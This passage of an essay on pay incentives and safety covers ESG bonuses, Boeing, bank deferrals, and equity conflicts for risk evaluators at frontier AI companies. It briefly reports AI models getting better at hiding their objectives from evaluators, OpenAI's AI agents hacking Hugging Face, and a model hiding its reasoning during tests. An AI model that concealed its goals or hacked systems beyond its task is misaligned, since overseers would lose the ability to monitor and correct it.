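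The effect of each type of scheme seemed to depend on what the company wanted to improve. For emissions, explicit targets were associated with a 41 percent lower emission intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business), while the other schemes made no difference. Employee safety followed the same pattern. For goals that are hard to measure, such as developing staff or working with local communities, schemes based on judgement were associated with better ratings and did at least as well as explicit ones. This supports the economic theory of Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, in which managers can use their judgement to reward performance that a formula can't capture.

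These results are weaker than they look for three reasons. A company may adopt an emissions target when it already expects emissions to fall, perhaps because it plans to close a coal plant. The employee safety figures are based on recorded incidents, so some of the improvement could be under-reporting, which rate-based bonuses encourage. For goals that are hard to measure, Michaely and colleagues had to rely on ratings, which may rise when a company writes a better report.

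Leaving the assessment of goals to judgement also seems to cost companies more. Michaely and colleagues found that chief executives earned 6.4 percent more at companies that used only hard-to-measure goals and assessed them by judgement, but found no such increase at companies with explicit schemes.

They also found that commercial databases, including ISS's, miss about half of the cases in which a company uses ESG pay. Cohen and colleagues relied on ISS data, so if many companies in their comparison group did have ESG pay, their study would understate any effect.

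A company could also reduce the financial rewards that compete with an ESG goal. A later study described in ProMarket suggests that weakening executives' financial incentives may lead them to put more of their effort into social and environmental progress. It found no change in short-term profits or share returns.

For common harms, an AI company could set an explicit target like those that were associated with lower emissions. For example, the owner of a video app could promise its executives a fixed bonus if the prevalence of humiliating clips fell below 0.07 percent. An outside auditor would check the sample, and the company would publish last year's figure beside the target. A frontier AI company has no such number for the risk that its model might help somebody make a weapon. Its board would have to judge the quality of the safety work instead, and outsiders would have trouble checking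 that judgement.

### Boeing after the door-plug failure

On 5 January 2024, a door panel came off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Two months later, Boeing increased the weight of safety and quality in its commercial aircraft unit's bonuses to 60 percent, as Malay Mail (2024) reported. The plan covered executives, managers and other employees. Financial results had previously made up 75 percent of the bonus score, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing to Tie More Worker Bonuses to Safety After Series of Lapses* (2024). Employees also had to complete courses on product safety and quality to receive any bonus, according to Aviation News Online's *60% of Boeing annual incentive payout*.

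This weight was much larger than most companies give to preventing harm, but it lasted only a year. For 2025, Boeing replaced the separate scores for its business units with a single company score covering more than 100,000 employees. Reuters reported that financial results made up 80 percent of that score, and safety, quality and progress on aircraft programmes shared the remaining 20 percent.

For a commercial aircraft worker with a $5,000 target bonus, a safety result 25 percent below target would have cost $750 at the 60 percent weight. At 20 percent, it would cost $250, even if the whole 20 percent depended on safety. As with Facebook's social goal, so many people also share the score that one mechanic's care hardly affects it.

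Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) shows how the company scored 2025:

| Part of the company score | Points at target | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40 | 76 |
| Core earnings per share | 20 | 0 |
| Revenue | 20 | 40 |
| Safety and execution | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 131 |

Boeing scored 15 points against a target of 20 for safety and execution, and 116 against a target of 80 for financial results, so the total was 131 percent of target. With no points for safety and execution, it would still have been 116 percent. Strong cash flow and revenue can therefore outweigh a complete failure on safety. A company could prevent this by dividing each score by its target and multiplying the results instead of adding the points. With Boeing's figures, this would give 1.45 × 0.75, or 109 percent, and a zero for safety and execution would cancel the bonus.

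The shared category also rewards both caution and speed. For safety, Boeing counted employee injuries, progress on its safety plan, and indicators developed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. For execution, it listed delays in certifying new 737 models and aircraft seats among its shortcomings. Certification is itself a safety check, so an engineer who asked for another test could help the safety part of the score but hurt the execution part.

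Boeing reports that rework on the 737 and 787 fell by 30 percent in 2025, and that its recorded injury rate was 1.54 on the standard scale, against a target of 1.6. It also reports that unfinished work on 737s leaving the factory fell by 75 percent from March 2024. In late 2025 the FAA agreed to let Boeing build more 737 MAX aircraft each month. That decision is better evidence of improvement than Boeing's own figures because the FAA had no bonus at stake.

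The bonus probably explains only a little of the improvement. Boeing also expanded training, simplified thousands of work instructions and added inspections at a supplier that built 737 fuselages. The 2025 improvements in rework came after safety's weight in the bonus had fallen. The FAA's production limit may have mattered more, because Boeing couldn't sell more aircraft until it had satisfied the regulator. With such a limit in place, even the revenue goal rewards safety. No US agency has to certify an AI model before its release, so a safety bonus at an AI company would have to work without that pressure.

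The accident affected Boeing executives' bonuses more than their total pay. Dave Calhoun, then chief executive, received no bonus for 2023 but still received a package worth $32.7 million, mostly in shares, according to Fortune (2024). Boeing then added a safety condition to the performance shares it granted executives in March 2024, then worth about $29.6 million. The number of shares they receive depends on three years of cash flow, and Boeing's *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements* describes a product-safety adjustment that can only reduce it. The three years end on 31 December 2026, so Boeing hasn't yet had to decide on a final reduction.

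### Deferred bonuses in banking

Banks have more experience with holding back pay until they know whether a decision was sound. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a trader could earn a large bonus on a deal that looked profitable in December and collapsed two years later. Regulators responded by making banks defer part of the bonus. A bank can cancel deferred pay before the employee receives it (malus) or demand money back afterwards (clawback).

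EU rules generally require banks to defer at least 40 percent of the bonus for staff whose decisions can endanger the bank, and 60 percent if the bonus is very large. The deferral lasts four or five years, depending on the bank and the person's seniority. Britain set a seven-year deferral for senior managers in 2016 but shortened it to four years in 2025. British rules also made bonuses subject to clawback for at least seven years after the award.

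Suppose Meta applied the 40 percent rule to the senior engineer whose Excellent ratings earn her a bonus of $37,950. She would receive $22,770 at once and $3,795 at the end of each of the next four years. If a serious fault in her work came to light after two and a half years, Meta could cancel the last two instalments, or $7,590. If it came to light after five years, Meta would already have paid the whole bonus and would have to ask her to return money she had paid tax on and perhaps spent.

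Deferring bonuses works best when the harm appears before the final payment. Many faults in AI products probably would appear in time, since users encounter them within months, but harm from a model that someone steals or misuses years later might not. For a harm as severe as a deadly pandemic, the loss of a bonus would also be trivial compared with the damage, and the company might no longer exist to cancel the bonus.

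Unlike an ordinary bonus, malus can also address harm that appears after an employee has left, because the bank can still cut her deferred pay. New employers can undermine this by compensating recruits for the deferred pay they give up. From 2017, British rules tried to ensure that these payments could also be cut for misconduct in the old job. AI companies that compete for the same engineers would need a similar agreement, or an engineer could escape a penalty by changing jobs.

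A bank also has to link the loss to a person. This is easier for a trade, which is recorded under the trader's name, than for an AI system, where hundreds of people may have chosen the data, trained the model and approved the release. If an AI company cancelled everyone's deferred pay, the penalty would be spread as widely as a company multiplier. If it penalised one engineer, it might choose the person who documented the fault, and colleagues would learn to keep worse records. A fairer rule would exempt anyone who had reported the problem before the release.

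Employees value delayed pay less than immediate pay. If the engineer at Meta would give up 10 percent to receive money a year sooner, her $15,180 in deferred instalments would be worth about $12,000 to her today. Meta would have to raise her pay by roughly $3,000 to make up the difference, or accept that some engineers would prefer a competitor that paid immediately.

Some banks raised fixed pay when regulators restricted bonuses. From 2014, the EU limited some bankers' bonuses to 100 percent of fixed pay, or 200 percent with shareholders' approval. Under the stricter limit, a banker who had earned €300,000 in salary and €900,000 in bonus could keep the same total by receiving €600,000 of each, but the amount the bank could later cancel through malus would fall by a third. Britain abolished its version of the limit in 2023, partly for this reason. An AI company that wants to use malus should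 therefore avoid restricting bonuses so tightly that it has to move the money into salaries.

It is hard to tell how much deferring bankers' pay reduced risk-taking. Regulators introduced deferral for most large banks within a few years, while also making banks hold more capital and supervising them more closely. If banks took fewer risks afterwards, any of these changes could have been the reason.

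Clawback has recovered money in some prominent cases. In April 2017, the US bank Wells Fargo announced that it would take back or cancel a further $75 million in pay from two former executives, after employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The bank acted after regulators fined it and an outside law firm helped its directors investigate. An AI company's board might be slower to penalise its executives if no regulator had established what went wrong.

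## Equity and the cost of objecting at frontier AI companies

Employees who own shares in a frontier AI company would lose money if a disaster lowered the share price, much as a banker's deferred bonus shrinks if a deal turns out badly. But they can also lose money when the company holds a model back to make it safer, because that may lower the price too. This conflict matters most for risk evaluators, whose judgement of danger bears on whether the company builds or releases a model.

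### How much stock employees own

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or $6 billion across about 4,000 employees (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Google, the next closest case, averaged about an inflation-adjusted $250,000 around the time it went public. Salaries for many jobs at OpenAI start at just over $200,000, so a typical employee probably earns several times as much in stock as in cash.

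Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion shares or rights in other forms. Each option gave its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.91, so the average option was worth about $80 at the offer price.

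*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the equity of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar average of over $40 million. Most employees have much less than that. *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employee millionaires* (IANS, 2026) cites outside estimates that about 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. If so, the median employee has only a little more than $10 million.

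The figures for the two companies aren't comparable. OpenAI's $1.5 million is one year's pay, while Anthropic's $44 million is what employees have accumulated over several years as the share price rose enormously.

### What a delay costs one evaluator

A hypothetical risk evaluator, Mira, earns a salary of $400,000 and has $10 million in her company's shares. Her report on a new model could delay its release. If a delay cuts the company's valuation by 10 percent, she loses $1 million, or two and a half years' salary. If her report raises the chance of a delay from 20 to 70 percent, writing it costs her $500,000 on average.

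A delay and a resignation cost employees different amounts. The table compares Mira with three other invented employees.

| Employee | Vested shares | Unvested shares | Loss if a delay cuts the price by 10% | Shares given up by leaving today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hire, four months in | none | $4 million | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Mira | $5 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
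| Early hire | $40 million | $4 million | $4.4 million | $4 million |
| Evaluator paid in cash | none | none | none | none |

The last column overstates the loss, because unvested shares are pay for work the employee hasn't done yet, and another company would also pay her. The early hire can resign and live comfortably on $40 million, but she loses the most from a delay. Great wealth may therefore make people more willing to quit over a danger but less willing to recommend that the company wait.

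Options can magnify the loss. If the share price fell 10 percent from $83, an option to buy at $2.91 would lose about 10 percent of its value, while an option to buy at $60 would lose 36 percent, falling from $23 to $14.70.

Mira's shares don't always give her a reason to favour a release. Suppose she believes that releasing the model now might cause a disaster that makes the company worthless, and that a delay would remove the danger. If she cared only about her shares, she would prefer the delay once the chance of disaster exceeded 10 percent, but at 5 percent she would prefer the release.

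Other people would find a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic AI incident intolerable, but an engineer's shares can't fall below zero, so they don't reflect any harm beyond the value of the company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors the harm from such an incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover.

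A 10 percent fall would be a strong reaction to a short delay. At Anthropic's initial valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the loss would be $150 billion, nearly nine times the company's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors would be more likely to react this way if they thought that a competitor had overtaken the company, or that the company would hold back its later models too. The price may also recover before the evaluator sells. Shares can fall this much for reasons unrelated to a safety report, as Anthropic's did on their first day of trading, when they opened at $111.50 and closed 13 percent lower at $97.17.

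### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed in 2024 that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash. Scholl argued that nearly everyone at these companies receives much of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe enough to build and release. The equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so anyone whose job is to warn of danger risks losing a lot of money by doing it. Cash pay would remove this conflict of interest without making evaluators poorer.

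One objection is that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else, because their warnings are then more convincing. If Mira recommends a delay that costs her $1 million, her colleagues can infer that she is serious. They may take a warning less seriously from an evaluator who has no shares and so loses nothing by giving it.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty with this argument. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and an evaluator who owns shares speaks up only when she is nearly certain.

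| Per 100 models | Evaluator with shares | Evaluator paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous models | 6 | 9 |
| Warnings about safe models | 2 | 18 |
| Dangerous models released without a warning | 4 | 1 |
| Chance that a warning is correct | 75% | 33% |

The evaluator's warnings are more believable when she holds shares only because she keeps some of her doubts to herself, and four dangerous models get through instead of one. The company can tolerate 18 false alarms if a warning leads to two more weeks of tests. But if a warning cancels the model, the company may prefer the evaluator with shares, or at least be tempted to ignore the one without them.

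Scholl replied that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then take the action it has already chosen for that level of risk. Scholl argued that the company's way of managing risk is broken if the outcome depends on how much the warning cost the evaluator. The critic who had raised the objection agreed, but did not expect AI companies to work that well and thought good rules were hard to write in advance, so still favoured paying evaluators in cash.

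A related objection is that a separate pay scheme could reduce colleagues' trust in evaluators by making them look like a rival camp. Colleagues may feel some loyalty to evaluators who are ordinary employees with ordinary pay, and accept a painful decision from them more easily. Scholl again answered that a risk estimate shouldn't count for more because its author seems loyal.

Financial auditing partly supports Scholl. US rules bar the accountants who audit a listed company from owning its shares, and investors don't usually distrust an audit because of this. But auditors come from outside the company and don't need its engineers to treat them as colleagues every day. They also depend on the client for their fees, so they have a conflict of interest even without owning shares.

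The same is true of an evaluator on a cash salary. She can lose her job if she annoys her manager, and the company may no longer need her if it shrinks after a long pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned no equity in the company as of February 2026, according to Fore, yet OpenAI competes as hard as any of its rivals. People can want to release a model for many reasons besides equity, including status and the belief that a competitor would be worse.

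### Is cash too expensive?

When Scholl made the proposal, others doubted that AI companies could afford it. One estimate in that discussion put the pay of mid-level engineers and researchers at the big companies at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 1,000 such people would cost roughly $600 million a year. Supporters answered that only a small fraction of the staff evaluate risk.

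Since then, stock pay has grown, but the companies have also become much richer. Replacing $1.5 million in stock for each of 100 risk evaluators would cost a company an extra $150 million a year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's share filing. Replacing the evaluators' stock would cost it about a tenth of one percent of that each year. Doing the same for all 5,300 employees would now be possible, though it would be a serious expense at about $8 billion a year.

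Evaluators may object to being paid in cash instead of equity more than the finance department would. Companies usually grant options at about the current share price, so options priced at $2.91 were probably granted when a share was worth about that much. At the offering, each share was worth $83, more than 28 times as much. An early evaluator who had taken the same value in cash would have missed nearly all of this gain. Recent hires can't expect a similar gain, which would value Anthropic at about $43 trillion, so cash is a better deal for them than it was for people who joined in 2022.

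Cash pay also doesn't affect the shares evaluators already own. If Mira keeps her $10 million in shares and is paid only in cash from now on, a 10 percent fall still costs her $1 million. The company would have to ask her to sell, which a stock market listing makes possible. IANS reports that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell a limited part of their shares from the first day, but *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. After that, Anthropic could require evaluators to sell on a fixed timetable, which would also stop them from timing a sale in response to an alarming test result.

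A company must also decide who counts as a risk evaluator. Company leaders, safety researchers and the red team (staff who try to make a model misbehave) are among those with the most influence over a release, but an engineer who trains the model may know more about its faults than any of them. If the definition is narrow, the chief executive keeps billions in shares and can still overrule everyone else. A broad definition costs more and makes it harder for people to move between safety and other work, because each move would change how the company pays them.

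Others in the discussion suggested new forms of pay. One was for companies to issue "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Somebody would have to judge when that had happened, and the money might arrive too late to affect how anyone behaves now. Another was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then award them an enormous prize. That would exclude good evaluators who need a salary and leave the rest dependent on whoever supported them in the meantime. An evaluator whose warning prevented a disaster would also struggle to prove she had been right.

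The debate relies more on reasoning about incentives than on measurements of how evaluators behave. A company could test whether cash pay changes evaluators' judgement by randomly choosing which of them receive it, then asking everyone to assess the same fictional test report. With 25 people in each group, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. Several companies would have to pool their results to detect a smaller difference as reliably.

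### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic after a career in grant-making and research on AI risk, was about to receive shares when he answered Scholl. He accepted that the conflict is real for employees who influence the trade-off between safety and commercial success, above all for leaders. He said shares might bias what an employee believes about the danger, or the employee might see the danger clearly and still choose what is best for a shareholder.

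Carlsmith thought that refusing the shares would go far towards solving this and would let outsiders see that it was solved. But he did not want to turn down so much money casually. He could give some of it away, fund his own projects, help his family or keep the freedom to change careers. He guessed that many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, should be glad that some Anthropic employees hadn't refused their shares, though he added that this depended on how much those employees gave and to whom.

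Carlsmith's provisional plan was to accept the equity and the resulting conflict of interest, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and sell or give up the shares if his role or the situation changed. However, he would still own the shares while judging whether they had biased him. He noted that even an employee whose shares hadn't vested would have a conflict, because they could expect to receive the shares by staying.

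Carlsmith also distinguished between several policies. A company could stop giving shares to anyone, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay level with everyone else's. If it did neither, colleagues could press safety staff to give up their equity voluntarily. Doing so would be a large pay cut for doing safety work, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more capable instead. Scholl's proposal avoids this problem as long as the cash matches the value of the equity.

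### Donation pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard. The company also matches employees' equity gifts with its own shares. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this gave prospective investors some idea of the cost to them. The pledges counter the charge that the founders are in it for the money, but they don't remove the financial conflict of interest. The $112 billion implies a total holding of $140 billion, so each founder would still have $4 billion on average after giving away 80 percent.

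A pledge can even raise the cost of a delay. If Mira promises half of her $10 million in shares to charity and the company matches it share for share, her charities will receive $10 million and she will keep $5 million. If a delay then lowers the share price by 10 percent, the charities lose $1 million and she loses $500,000. If she cares about her charities as much as about herself, she will count that as a loss of $1.5 million, 50 percent more than the $1 million she would have lost without the pledge. She may believe that an unsafe model would harm her charities' causes more than a smaller donation would, but she would have to make that judgement with $1.5 million at stake.

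The charities also gain a financial stake in the share price. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the initial valuation, into a public benefit fund. If groups that study AI safety come to depend on gifts from the company's employees, they may hesitate to support a pause that would shrink those gifts.

Giving shares away early is a cleaner solution than promising to give them away later. A spokesperson for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund AI safety work through Coefficient Giving, told The New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. An evaluator who did the same would have no personal stake left, though she might still want the nonprofit to do well.

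### The interview question about a worthless stock

By August 2026, Anthropic was reportedly asking job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that they had answered honestly that this would not make them happy. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) also reports that chief executive Dario Amodei was said to be worried about keeping employees who were committed to the mission.

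The question may put off a few people who care only about money, and it warns new employees that the company might do this. But it is a weak test because candidates lose nothing by giving the answer Anthropic wants, and some were paying more than $4,000 for private coaching to get through the interviews. A company could learn more by offering evaluators a choice between shares and an equal sum in cash, although someone might choose cash because they expected the share price to fall.

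### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) applies Scholl's principle to one group, the "financially disinterested trustees" of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic evidently thinks that people who oversee the company on behalf of the public should not profit from its shares. However, the evaluators who give the board its information about danger generally do own shares.

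Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of shares that lets them vote on limited matters but carries no claim on the company's profits. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees who together hold $232 billion in equity could join the founders in overruling trustees who were chosen because they hold none. They might do so to make the company safer, but nobody could rule out a financial motive.

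As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. That gives directors legal room to delay a model even if shareholders lose money, but it doesn't compensate employees whose shares lose value as a result.

Nolan reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. In those pages, Anthropic acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern about catastrophic or existential risks from AI. It also warns that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline as a result". This makes evaluators' pay more important, because Mira's shares can hardly change what she reports when a test gives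 a clear result, but they could influence her judgement when the evidence is ambiguous.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and suggests that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Investors who believe this haven't allowed for a long voluntary delay, so one would surprise them and probably lower the share price further. Anthropic could reduce that shock and the cost to its evaluators by telling investors how often it expects safety findings to delay a release.

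### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take back equity that employees had already earned. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused, even though he believed this meant giving up shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. For the invented early hire in the table, such a rule would raise the cost of leaving as a critic from $4 million to $44 million and bind her for life.

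Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company similar powers. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

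A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out, because employees who keep quiet give the company no reason to act. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many former employees would have spoken about safety without the agreement.

Private companies also have power over former employees because they decide who may sell shares in the occasional sales they arrange with investors. OpenAI's documents allowed it to exclude former employees from these sales, but in June 2024 it promised to treat them like current employees. Listing on a stock exchange largely removes this power, because former employees can sell to anyone once the restrictions on selling their shares end.

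### Waiting periods and Jacob Coxon's resignation

OpenAI has also reduced the equity that new employees lose by leaving early. In 2025, it shortened the time they must work before any equity vests from a year to six months, and in December it abolished the waiting period. It wanted new staff to take risks without fearing they would lose their jobs before receiving any shares. An employee who left after four months with a $4 million grant vesting evenly over four years would keep about $333,000 with no waiting period, but nothing with a six-month one.

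Anthropic still had a six-month wait before equity began to vest in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned after four months. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". In his resignation post, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably already holding their shares.

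Coxon's resignation supports the argument that a costly warning is more credible, since the shares he lost became part of the story. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had a financial interest. A warning that damaged only Anthropic might have helped OpenAI, but Coxon was warning about the whole industry. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force companies to do so later.

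Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A senior safety employee could therefore agree with a damaging criticism in public, but a junior evaluator might not assume that she could do the same.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay urging safety-minded employees to follow Coxon's example. An employee who leaves and sells her shares no longer has a conflict of interest, and the company loses her skills. Her departure also removes a cautious person from the next release decision. If the four most worried of ten evaluators resign before a vote on a model, the company may replace them with people who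 worry less, and the remaining six may feel more exposed when they object.

An employee can also resign only once. If Mira leaves over a moderate danger this year, she won't be able to object from inside the company when a worse one appears, but if she waits for the worst case, she may wait too long. An evaluator who expects to change few decisions from inside has a stronger reason to accept Bengio's advice than one whose objections regularly delay releases.

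### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

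The three dispute this and say they don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article Koch wrote with two other people, gives more of their account. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an error by OpenAI, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

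Korbak had been a contact for METR, an outside group that OpenAI had let examine an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. His job therefore required him to share some information with outsiders, and the dispute is partly about how much. Koch sees the dismissals as proof that AI companies can't police themselves. That goes further than the public evidence, because the article's writers, who include advocates for whistleblowers, hadn't established what information the researchers shared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its infrastructure design secret, because the details could help someone attack it or steal a model.

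Whatever the truth, other evaluators at OpenAI now have to guess which conversations with outsiders could make them lose their jobs and unvested shares. A company can reduce that fear by writing down in advance what its staff may share with an approved evaluator. It could also use outside evaluators with no job or shares at the company to lose, provided it gives them enough access to judge the model.

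### What the law protects

The law probably didn't protect the three researchers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said Californian law generally protects whistleblowers from dismissal only if they report internally or go to the government or law enforcement. Nolan quotes him as saying that he knows of no law covering disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that the law probably shouldn't cover them. Bullock reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

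California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. A catastrophic risk is roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report internally.

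Many of the problems an evaluator finds would fall short of this standard. A model that sometimes hides its reasoning during tests is worrying, but she might struggle to call it a specific and substantial danger. General whistleblower laws may not help either, because they mostly cover breaches of the law, and releasing a model after too few tests may be legal. In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint about whistleblower laws and asked the companies not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

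The protected routes became more useful in autumn 2026, because an evaluator with evidence could take it to officials who were already investigating. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI.

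Even a perfect whistleblower law would cover only part of the cost of objecting. It could let an evaluator sue a company that dismisses her, but it couldn't compensate her if her warning lowered the value of her shares. A lawsuit may also take years, during which she has no salary from the company and can't sell her unvested shares.

A company could go beyond the law by promising that any evaluator it dismisses will keep the shares due to vest over the following year, unless she has committed serious misconduct. An independent arbitrator would have to decide whether she had, because misconduct can be disputed. OpenAI accuses its three former researchers of breaking its rules, and they deny it. For Mira, who has $5 million vesting evenly over the next two years, the promise would protect $2.5 million.

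## Safety teams, embedded specialists and volunteer champions

Mira might soften a report on a dangerous model because of her shares, and possibly also because of her manager. If the head of the team that builds the model writes her performance review, she depends on the person her report would delay. She can report bad news more freely if the head of a separate safety team writes her review, but then she may not see the model until a week before its release.

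Companies organise harm-reducing work in three ways. Some set up a separate team with its own goals and managers. Others put a specialist, such as a privacy engineer, inside each product team. Many also rely on champions, who volunteer to promote security, privacy or fairness in their own team alongside their main job. A large company may use all three.

| | Separate team | Specialist in a product team | Champion |
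|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the review | A safety manager | Usually the product team's manager | The manager of their main job |
| What counts as success | Less harm, finished tests, or standards that others adopt | A good launch, sometimes with a target for harm | The main job, with perhaps a line about the volunteer work |
| Who controls staff and computing power | The team's leader, within a budget set by senior leaders | The product team | The product team, so champions mostly use spare time |
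| Usual way of failing | Product teams overrule it, or the company closes it | The specialist gives way as the launch date approaches | The work stops when the champion is busy or leaves |

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for separating easily measured tasks from those that are hard to measure favours a separate safety team. But their model doesn't account for product managers who can refuse to use what that team builds.

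### Facebook's integrity teams

Facebook called its work against misinformation, hate speech and polarisation "integrity". Its Civic Integrity team began in 2018 as an offshoot of the group that built election-day reminders. Zuckerberg agreed to create the team but at first gave it no extra staff, according to a former employee in Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, a 2021 article drawing on documents Frances Haugen released. A small group therefore had to split its time between election tools and harmful political posts. To launch something, integrity staff had to explain how it would affect growth and engagement.

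Facebook tested harm-reducing models the same way as models meant to keep people scrolling. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes how engineers tested each new model on a small share of users and measured likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too much, they discarded the model, even if its purpose was to catch posts that broke the rules.

Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, formed a task force in 2017 to study whether maximising engagement was dividing users politically. It found a correlation and concluded that lowering polarisation would reduce engagement. In 2018 it proposed several remedies, such as recommending a wider range of groups, and admitted that some were "antigrowth". Most did not go ahead, and the task force disbanded. A former AI researcher told Hao that his team had also proposed showing less depressing material to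 users who seemed vulnerable, and that leaders hesitated over this too. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no record of the proposal.

This affected careers because Facebook's reviews and salaries depended on finishing projects. Hao reports that employees quickly learned to drop work that met resistance and continue work their leaders had ordered. Suppose an engineer works on two safety proposals in half a year, each with a 30 percent chance of approval. She has a 49 percent chance of reaching her review with nothing launched. With two projects that leaders want, each with an 80 percent chance, the risk is 4 percent. A separate team can correct for this only if its managers give credit for sound proposals that others reject.

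Leaders did support some safety projects. One tried to predict from viewers' comments whether someone streaming live video was about to attempt suicide, so that reviewers could alert the emergency services. It did not require changing how posts were ranked and hardly affected engagement. The former researcher dismissed it as mostly a publicity stunt because the prediction was so difficult. Facebook disputed this and said the team had since identified users at risk and increased the number of welfare checks, but published no accuracy figures.

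Another separate team, which later became Responsible AI, started in April 2018 with five people. Its leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had built much of Facebook's machine learning. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money for work that didn't help growth. That September, three weeks after Donald Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero and made bias in AI the team's top priority. The team then got more money and staff. Facebook denied that it had chosen this work to protect growth, and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

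The team developed Fairness Flow, a tool that compares a model's accuracy across groups of users. The engineer who found a high error rate for one regional accent could have used such a tool. But in 2021 Facebook still didn't require any product team to use it, and Hao reports that pay incentives remained tied to engagement and growth.

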